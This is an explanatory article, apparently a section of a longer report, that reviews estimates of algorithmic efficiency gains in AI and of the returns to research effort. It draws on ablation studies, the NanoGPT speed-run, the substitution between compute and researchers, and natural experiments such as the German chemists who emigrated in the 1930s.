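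MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher range of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that an earlier model had already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A developer can catch up through distillation, for example, by training a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, on which DistilBERT depended.

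Estimates that agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates of threefold or fourfold improvement a year. Two are for the compute needed to train a model, and the third is for the cost of running one. The article attributes most of the improvement in running cost to distillation.

### Testing the innovations separately

These rates don't show which innovations caused the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system. They took a small transformer and replaced its optimiser, position encoding, normalisation (which keeps values inside the network in a stable range) and other modern parts with older versions. Each time, they measured how much more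 compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Before the transformer, the usual design for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Going from an LSTM to a transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, but multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. One possible reason is that two changes sometimes solve the same problem, such as unstable training, so the second adds little.

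The researchers took rough figures from other studies for three innovations they did not test in experiments: twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. All the innovations together came to about 76-fold, about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

Their explanation for most of the gap is that some innovations save more compute when the training run is larger. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted the equation

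prediction error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

C is training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the error that would remain even in the best possible model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent α (alpha) describes how quickly the avoidable error, meaning the error above 1.9, falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removed 19 per cent of the avoidable error in the transformer and 14 per cent in the LSTM.

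Because of this small difference, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Within the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at a high level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the lines to the larger training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

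The researchers also trained a "retro" transformer with older versions of four parts. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the newer parts saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size the researchers tried.

The other innovation whose value grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on size. DeepMind researchers, whose work produced a model called Chinchilla, found in 2022 that size and text should grow about equally. With a hundred times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule increases both roughly tenfold.

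At the scales Kaplan's team tested, the choice of rule hardly mattered. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 for a training run of 10²⁰ operations. The factor rises to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they treat as the 2023 level, and to about 18 at 10²⁴.

At the 2023 level, the study divides the total gain as follows:

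| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. Two successive tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each counts for half of it. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

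The study can explain a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year, and two changes account for 88 per cent of it. Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain 6.5 times larger. If their estimate is correct, the same two changes explain about 72 per cent of that larger gain.

The total is very uncertain. The study reports its results at roughly 100,000 times the compute of its largest training runs, which Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version, called "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain across that range.

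Both comparisons also depend on assumptions about what developers would otherwise have done. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and equally careful tuning might have made large LSTMs more efficient. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, and those that had always used enough text gained nothing from the correction.

### Why efficiency depends on compute growth

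If an innovation saves more compute at larger scales, measured efficiency can rise as models grow, even without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design and get larger in line with the historical growth in training compute, about 4.1-fold a year. Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63 per cent more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

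Progress has been much slower for developers with little compute. The study's estimate of the total gain since 2012 is perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for the largest models.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which

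capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so that capability is 100. Improving the algorithms tenfold changes nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of them. Doubling the compute raises capability to 400. In such a world, a company that hired many more researchers but bought no more chips would see no benefit.

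They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept enlarging their training runs and needed such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that save compute at a fixed scale. There is little evidence about how many of those exist, because compute has never stopped growing.

Testing new ideas can require compute as well. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Small experiments can mislead. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of his models, and Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't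 look good at large scale." The transformer is a partial exception. Google's team needed only eight chips to test it, though nobody could have measured its full advantage at that scale.

### How much comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of methods and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. The oldest methods were those of GPT-2, and the oldest text came from web pages recommended by Reddit users. The newest text came from much larger copies of the web, which software had filtered to keep the passages most useful for training. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

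For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains overlapped, so together they made training about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year, rather than 44 times, the product of the two gains.

The advantage of data may shrink in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has to use its limited capacity on the best text, whereas a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. They also point out that measuring work on methods by the compute it saves undervalues that work. Many improvements allow a training run to grow without becoming unstable or running out of memory, and this benefit hardly shows up in experiments with small models.

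*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues more broadly that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress. To improve test performance, developers have trained newer models on large amounts of machine-generated text and exercises in mathematics and programming. Older models such as Llama 2 were trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge also points to the large sums companies pay for data. Surge AI, which sells training data, has reported over $1 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI.

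Designing a better data filter is usually formal research, but paying thousands of people to write and check answers is mainly a purchase. If purchased data caused much of the improvement, a forecaster who attributes it to the growing number of researchers will expect too much from hiring more of them. However, Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that many past improvements in data were the kind automated researchers could find by trying different collections and measuring the results. Extra effort on such work might yield large gains, at least until unused text runs low.

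### Training GPT-2 again

People have kept training models to GPT-2's level, which provides a check on these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, they measure the gain in training time, not operations, and give no source for it.

Figures from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, suggest that a number of this size mixes algorithms with cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000. It used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy's own program now reaches a slightly higher score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours, using eight newer NVIDIA chips, for about $73. That is a roughly 600-fold fall in cost, which has three parts:

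- The run became about 55 times shorter.
- It used a quarter as many chips.
- The price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3.

The second and third parts together make up a factor of about 11 and mostly reflect better and cheaper chips. The 55-fold reduction in time, about 1.8-fold a year, is closer to a measure of software progress. It still includes some hardware progress, because the eight new chips together are faster than the 32 old ones, as well as better training data and programs that keep the chips busier.

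*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates these last effects separately in the NanoGPT speed-run. Between 2024 and 2026, almost all the gain came from needing fewer operations. Using the chips better contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But the contest started from a program that already used the chips well, so such engineering may have mattered much more before 2024.

Hernandez and Brown found an even larger gap in image recognition between the fall in cost and the improvement in algorithms. In a public contest, the cost of reaching one level of accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the number of operations needed to reach it had fallen only tenfold by their measurements. Better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip also contributed to the fall in cost.

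The estimates for small models are fairly close together, while those for large models and for catching up are much higher:

| Source | What improved | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, from both data and methods | 1.6-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7-fold |
| Karpathy | Training time for GPT-2's level, including some hardware gains | 1.8-fold |
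| Gundlach and colleagues | Innovations the study counted, at the compute of the time | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models | 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The whole development process | 3- to 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | The whole development process, best guess | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold |

One would expect this pattern if efficiency gains grow with scale, but it does not prove that they do, because the higher estimates also include post-training and distillation.

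### Few breakthroughs, many attempts

If a few ideas produced most of the gain, the number of papers or researchers is a poor predictor of progress. Researchers published thousands of papers on language models between 2012 and 2023, but two changes account for most of the gain in the reconstruction. Those changes became more valuable each year as compute grew, and the number of researchers grew over the same period. Estimates that divide efficiency growth by growth in research effort could therefore attribute to research some gains that came from additional compute.

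Two events are also too few to show how often such ideas appear. If they arrive at random but at a constant average rate, two in eleven years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from one every 45 years to two every three years. We can't tell from history alone whether twice as many researchers would have found a third.

But rare successes can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose that one project in a thousand produces an idea as important as the transformer. A field with 300 projects a year then has a 26 per cent chance of at least one such idea in a given year. Doubling the number of projects to 600 raises the chance to 45 per cent, though either field would still have no such idea in most years. This assumes that the additional projects are as promising as the first 300 and do not repeat them.

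Small improvements can also add up. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an analysis by METR, 36 people set 77 records in the speed-run between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain, with each record improving it by less than 5 per cent on average. Muon's 1.35-fold gain accounts for only about 9 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Effort seems to predict progress reasonably well for this kind of refinement, although many of the records may have no value outside the contest.

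Formal research also gets a larger share of the credit when innovations are weighted by the compute they saved instead of simply counted, because both dominant changes came from organised research at company laboratories. Some of that credit is questionable, since the Chinchilla rule corrected a mistake that other formal researchers had made two years earlier. The 3.7-fold gain reflects the compute wasted by following the mistaken rule as much as the value of the new one.

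The reconstruction stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so later innovations could change its conclusions. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models, such as o1, gained as much on certain science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. These models also cost more to run, which a measure of training compute doesn't include. Epoch AI also observes that AI systems improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explain that more easily than old ideas becoming more valuable.

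Measures of training efficiency miss some of the most useful innovations. FlashAttention saves time and energy but does not reduce the number of operations, so it barely changes measured efficiency. Grouped-query attention and llama.cpp reduce the resources needed to run finished models, but not to train them. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful to customers but barely affects its pre-training efficiency.

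## Research effort and progress compared over time

Tracing studies and experiments that remove one innovation at a time divide up the credit for past progress. To predict what more research would bring, economists estimate the return to research, r, from past growth rates:

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort.

Both rates have to be logarithmic, so that a tripling counts as 1.58 doublings.

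The formula follows from the Jones equation only if technology has been growing at a steady rate. For example, a laboratory that stops hiring still makes discoveries the next year. Its technology improves while its research effort stays constant, so the formula gives an infinite return.

After a hiring boom, the formula instead underestimates r. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true r is 1, and a laboratory's effort and technology have both been growing by 25 per cent a year. The laboratory then begins to triple its effort every year. Technology speeds up only gradually, so the formula gives an r of 0.37 for the first three years. This can affect estimates for AI because many of the available staff figures start in late 2022, when the success of ChatGPT set off a hiring boom.

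### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) is the best-known study comparing research effort with progress over time. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an equivalent number of researchers. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by that number. Research productivity in the United States as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

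Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so the return to research on chips was about 5. Each further doubling of density therefore needed fairly little extra staff. People often cite the fall in research productivity as evidence that additional research achieves little, but it shows only that a constant staff could not have kept up the same percentage growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites similar returns of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though it says both may be somewhat too high.

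The return for the whole American economy is far lower. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives Bloom and colleagues' figure as about 0.32 and its own replication as 0.25. At 0.32, research effort has to double about three times for technology to double once. If research produced only half of the growth attributed to it in these estimates, 0.32 would become 0.16.

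### Estimates for software

AI software could resemble chips, the wider economy or neither, so Epoch AI made separate estimates for software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers. They measure how much each improvement raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Epoch AI converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, or a 95 per cent interval from about 0.53 to 1.12.

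An advantage of the chess data is that they measure the progress and effort of the same people, because every change has to go through the tests. But the estimate describes the return to running more tests, which could differ from the return to employing more programmers.

For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it counted the authors of relevant papers as research effort. It started from a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed the range using that single growth rate. One data point can't reveal whether the Jones equation fits a field at all. The central estimates, which Forethought lists, were:

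- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within given limits
- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, measured by how much practice a program needs
- 3.5 for programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true

All four estimates are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate than to any of these.

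Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In the median family of algorithms, efficiency on large problems improved by 28 per cent a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. But most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm, and the number who do may have grown at a different rate.

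Forethought then uses its judgement to make two upward adjustments, each of up to a factor of two. One is for techniques such as fine-tuning, which multiply the gains from more efficient training, and the other is for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Its best guess for AI software is an r between 1 and 4. It also relies on judgement when it reduces this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

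The reduction accounts for the objection that growing computing power may have driven much of the past progress in software. More chips allow more experiments and larger training runs, and each new scale may bring easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. Forethought replies that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But such experiments would not replace any easy improvements that come with each new scale, and Forethought accepts that the difficulty of finding new ideas might rise much faster if the stock of chips were fixed.

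### A return of about 1 for AI laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues apply the formula to leading AI companies. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, following the estimate for language models by Ho and colleagues. For research effort, they average the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The economists treat both as threefold. Effort therefore triples too, and

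r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, but the split doesn't affect this result, because the average of two equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights. The calculation leaves out AI labour, assuming it was still a small part of research spending. It also assumes that AI companies' experimental compute grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips.

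Other plausible inputs give very different returns:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effort doubles each year | Effort triples each year | Effort quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The two growth rates also come from different periods. Efficiency gains averaged threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures mostly cover the years since 2022. Staff can't have tripled every year since 2012, because a team of ten would have grown to 1.8 million by 2023. Computing power might have grown that fast, since the compute used in training has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

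The return for the longer period therefore depends on whether chips count as research effort. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23 per cent a year. If that rate held throughout and people were the only input, r would be 5.3. If chips made up two thirds of research spending and grew 4.5-fold a year, r would be about 1. The comparison is rough because compute for training may not grow at the same rate as compute for experiments. But it shows that anyone who calculates the return from headcount alone may credit researchers with gains that came from their chips.

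Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07. He mainly measures how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen, because this determines how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips. Half the weight goes to an estimate from the prices of open models, which implies a 3.2-fold gain a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is divided equally among three estimates of training efficiency. One of these counts only the gains that do not depend on scale, which come to just 9 per cent a year. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so

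r = ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.07, using unrounded rates.

To estimate the uncertainty in r, Tadepalli drew each input 200,000 times from a range of plausible values. The 95 per cent interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and 56 per cent of the resulting values are above 1. Doubling research effort would eventually raise efficiency by 37 per cent at the lower end of the interval and multiply it by nearly six at the upper end.

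Tadepalli's figure is close to that of Cunningham and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because both calculations use the same estimate of progress in language models and rely on Epoch AI's staff data. Cunningham and colleagues include chips in research effort, while Tadepalli's central estimate counts only people. When he gives experimental compute a weight of two thirds, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year, which would lower his r to 0.8. His staff figures begin in late 2022, but his price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

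He also lists a higher estimate for language models from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), with a central value of 1.89. Together, the published estimates look like this:

| Field | Source | r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | Not given here | Research spending divided by wages |
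| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Leading AI laboratories | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | None given | Staff and chips |
| Leading AI laboratories | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Authors of papers |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Mainly staff |
| Algorithms in general | Forethought | About 4 | None given | Programmers and graduates |
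| Computer chips | Bloom and colleagues | About 5 | None given | Research spending divided by wages |

### Progress that laboratories did not cause

The estimates for AI laboratories assume that the laboratories' research effort produced the entire gain in efficiency. Some of the gain may have come from people not counted in the staff figures, such as university researchers or the contestants who developed Muon. Suppose these people produced 30 per cent of the growth in efficiency and would have done so whatever the laboratories did. The laboratories would then account for 1.11 of the 1.58 efficiency doublings in a year. Their effort still doubled 1.58 times, so r would fall from 1 to 0.7.

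With an r of 0.7, doubling the laboratories' effort would eventually make algorithms 62 per cent more efficient instead of 100 per cent. This assumes that laboratories and outsiders look for different improvements. If they compete for the same ones, and λ and β are both 1, the gain is 70 per cent, because doubling the laboratories' effort raises total effort by 70 per cent.

A correction of this size can change a forecast of runaway progress. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency would keep doubling at a constant pace if r were exactly 1. Forethought calculates that if r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the one before. If the first took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. But if r were 1.89 before the correction, it would still be about 1.3 afterwards, and progress would accelerate.

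Nobody has measured the 30 per cent, and the right figure could be much higher. Gains that appear only because training runs have become larger also do not respond to research effort. Dividing Tadepalli's 9 per cent for scale-independent progress by the growth of laboratory staff gives an r of only about 0.1. This underestimates what research achieves, since researchers had to invent the methods that work so well at large scale. It is a better estimate of what researchers could do if training runs stopped growing.

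Subtracting all of the outsiders' work would remove too much, because the part that builds on the laboratories' research responds to laboratory effort and should stay in the estimate.

Errors in measuring staff can push r in the other direction. Suppose a company grows from 300 to 900 employees in a year, mostly by hiring salespeople, while its research staff grows from 200 to 400. If efficiency triples, r is 1 when calculated from total headcount but 1.58 when calculated from research staff. Counting researchers also makes r too low if new researchers are less productive than existing ones, because effective effort then grows more slowly than the research staff. AI assistance makes r too high, since it adds effort that a headcount doesn't include.

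### What doubling the researchers alone would do

The return to research is how much more progress results when total research effort grows. A company that doubles its number of researchers but buys no chips less than doubles its total effort. The size of the increase depends on how the company divides its spending between researchers and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues reason that when a budget is divided optimally, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If a third of spending goes to researchers and the rest to chips, their elasticities are one third and two thirds.

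If these proportions stay the same as the laboratory grows,

research effort = constant × researchers^(1/3) × chips^(2/3).

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 per cent. Doubling the number of chips would increase effort by 59 per cent but cost twice as much as doubling the researchers.

Increasing research effort by 26 per cent makes progress 12 per cent faster at first if λ is 0.5. If r is 1, efficiency eventually becomes 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and if r is 0.7, about 18 per cent higher. A forecaster who assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress therefore predicts a far larger effect than these figures support.

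The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that companies' spending on each input reflects its value to research. The one-third share comes from the cost of developing particular models, and a whole research budget may be divided differently. Companies buy some chips to serve customers or because they expect to need them later, and may get others at special prices through partnerships. They pay employees partly in shares, whose value can rise many times over. They may also be unable to train and manage new people as fast as they would like to hire them. If so, an additional researcher is worth more than their salary, and 26 per cent is too low.

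### Whether researchers can replace chips

The 26 per cent also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 1. For a doubling, other values give fairly similar results unless the elasticity is close to zero. They differ enormously for the large increases that AI labour might bring. The table shows total research effort, relative to its starting level, when researchers begin with a third of spending and the number of chips stays fixed:

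| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 20.0 |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

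Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two appear to be good substitutes. They then considered that researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the company's best one, so that each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. When they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

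An invented example shows how the same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of computing falls by nine tenths, and a company that used to spend equally on staff and computing now spends three times as much on computing as on staff. It then has 30 times as much compute per employee as before. A 30-fold rise in that ratio after a tenfold change in relative prices implies an elasticity of about 1.5.

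If the company's largest models have also grown to need 100 times as much compute, a near-frontier experiment has become ten times as expensive despite the cheaper chips, and the company can afford only 0.3 times as many per employee as before. The elasticity is then about 0.5. The company spent more in both calculations, but in the first it was buying something that had become cheaper, as buyers do when it can replace something else. In the second, the price had risen, and buyers spend more in that case when they can't manage without the thing they are buying.

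Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. One argument for the second is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct input. But this test is only reliable if the rest of the model is correct, and both versions could be wrong.

The data are a more serious problem for the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. By their measure, each company could therefore always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it depends on a quantity they assumed was constant.

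The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in the same year. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, not a third as much. The sources may define research differently. An error that was the same every year would not affect the estimated elasticities, but a change in the ratio over time would.

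Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data and with different assumptions. The second version always gave an elasticity near or below zero. The first version's estimate was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a shortage of compute limits research when the elasticity is below 1, as it is at 0.89. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1.

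If the elasticity is below 1, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating progress only if β were negative. A negative β would mean that a constant human staff was already producing faster and faster percentage growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Researchers might get around the limit by learning to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller experiments. The second version assumes that this ability stays the same, and the data don't show how far AI researchers could improve it.

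### Counting papers instead of progress

Before these estimates, the main evidence on the returns to research came from counts of papers, citations and patents. The review by AI Impacts found that returns to scale differed between countries and universities. One study of countries' overall research found increasing returns in more than two thirds of its sample. In those countries, doubling the number of researchers and the amount of equipment would more than double the output of papers. Another study, on economics research, found increasing returns in every country except the United States.

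Results for universities were mixed. Economics research showed constant returns in British universities, while in Dutch ones the result depended on each university's specialisation. Studies that counted teaching as well as research found roughly constant returns in Australia and England, and decreasing returns on average in the United States. A study of one Taiwanese university found increasing returns in the five departments furthest from the ideal size.

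AI Impacts suggests that a country may have too few universities, each of which is too large. Bureaucracy may also slow down large universities without slowing down a whole country, and the national data include research outside universities. Most of the studies compared each institution with the best performers in the sample. This method always rates at least one institution as fully efficient, however wasteful it is, and is sensitive to data errors. AI Impacts therefore reports only whether returns increase or decrease, not by how much.

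These studies compare large and small institutions in the same period, so they are closer to evidence about λ than about r. If ideas in a field were rapidly getting harder to find, but equally so for large and small universities, the studies could still find constant returns. They also cannot separate the effect of extra researchers from that of extra equipment.

Publishing more papers may even slow a field's progress. Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers, and new papers were less likely to join them. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year. The correlation between successive rankings, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was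 about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and about 0.74 in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and that when many new ideas compete for attention, none of them gains support.

AI is a good test case because the field has grown quickly. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, accepted about 680 papers in 2017 and about 5,300 in 2025, an increase of 29 per cent a year. If leading papers determined practical progress, Chu and Evans's results would suggest that AI progress should have been slowing. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency show no clear slowdown, although they are too uncertain to rule one out. Measuring research effort by the number of papers would give an r of more than 4, far above the estimates based on laboratory staff and chips.

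Citations may also be a poor guide to which techniques developers use. AI researchers still cite the 2014 paper on the optimiser Adam, but Moonshot adapted a newer one, Muon, for larger language models within months of its appearance in a public contest. Developers can test whether a new optimiser saves compute, so they do not need to wait for a paper about it to become famous. This is only one example, and Chu and Evans may still be right about ideas that take years of work before anyone can test them.

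## What happened when researchers or funds were added

Estimates of r compare growth in research effort with growth in technology, but they cannot show that one caused the other. People and money tend to go where progress already looks likely. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Gleevec, a cancer drug that grew out of research on how cells signal to each other. Its success may have drawn public and private money into that field. Companies would then have obtained more patents after public funding rose, even if the publicly funded scientists had discovered nothing. Conversely, if a government spends most on the diseases that are hardest to treat, research will look less productive than it is.

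Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the amount of research for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. They compare the affected fields with similar unaffected ones. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, the event caused the difference between them.

### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the German government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of these later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines what happened to American inventions in the émigrés' fields.

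The US patent office sorts inventions into classes. The émigrés held patents in 60 classes, and other German chemists held patents in a further 106, which served as the comparison group. After 1933, American inventors' patents rose from 149 to 287 a year in the average émigré class, a gain of 138, and from 218 to 249 in the average comparison class, a gain of about 30. The difference was about 108 patents a year. Moser and colleagues then adjusted for the age of each class, foreign inventors' patents and agreements between companies to share patents, which reduced the difference to 75, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison classes. They left out the émigrés' own patents, so the increase came from other inventors.

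Because the émigrés might have chosen promising fields after they arrived, Moser and colleagues also sorted the classes by where the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning careers in America. The estimated gain rose to 71 per cent. One possible reason is that prejudice had kept émigrés out of the best fields. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

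Patenting in the two groups of classes followed similar trends before 1933. The effect then developed slowly, and the gap between the groups was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s. The increase came from inventors new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive.

Because of this delay, other causes may also have contributed, such as post-war demand that happened to favour the émigrés' fields. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue its own earlier trend, the estimates became less precise, and many of the single-year effects were no longer statistically significant.

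The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes is 4,500 a year, or more than 170 for each of the 26 professors. Some patents belong to several classes, so the true number is lower, but it still seems too large for 26 people to have caused. Moser and colleagues point out that the professors were a small part of a larger migration, and that younger German chemists worked in the same fields. Without knowing how much research effort the whole migration added, we can't convert the 31 per cent into an elasticity.

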